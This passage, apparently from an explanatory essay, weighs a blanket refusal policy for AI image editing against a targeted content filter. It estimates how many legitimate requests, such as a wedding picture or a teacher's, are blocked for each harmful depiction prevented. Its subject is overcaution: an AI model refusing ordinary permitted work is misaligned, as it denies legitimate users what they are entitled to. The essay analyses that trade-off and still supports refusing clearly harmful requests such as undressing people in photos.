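The result is sensitive to the other assumptions. Assuming no substitution, if the content filter caught only half of the harmful requests, the blanket refusal would block 18 extra legitimate requests for each extra harmful depiction it prevented, instead of 54. If 9,000 of the 10,000 requests were harmful and the filters worked as first described, that ratio would fall below one. The proportion of harmful requests may well be that high among requests to undress people in uploaded photographs, which is a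 reason to refuse that whole category. A content rule can do this without also refusing the wedding picture.

Legitimate users can also try other tools. If half of them succeed, the blanket refusal denies 4,050 extra people what they wanted, rather than 8,100. But the people who give up may be those with the least time or technical skill, such as the teacher, while someone determined to humiliate a former partner keeps looking. A company could learn more by asking a sample of refused users what they did next, though few of those who made something harmful would admit it.
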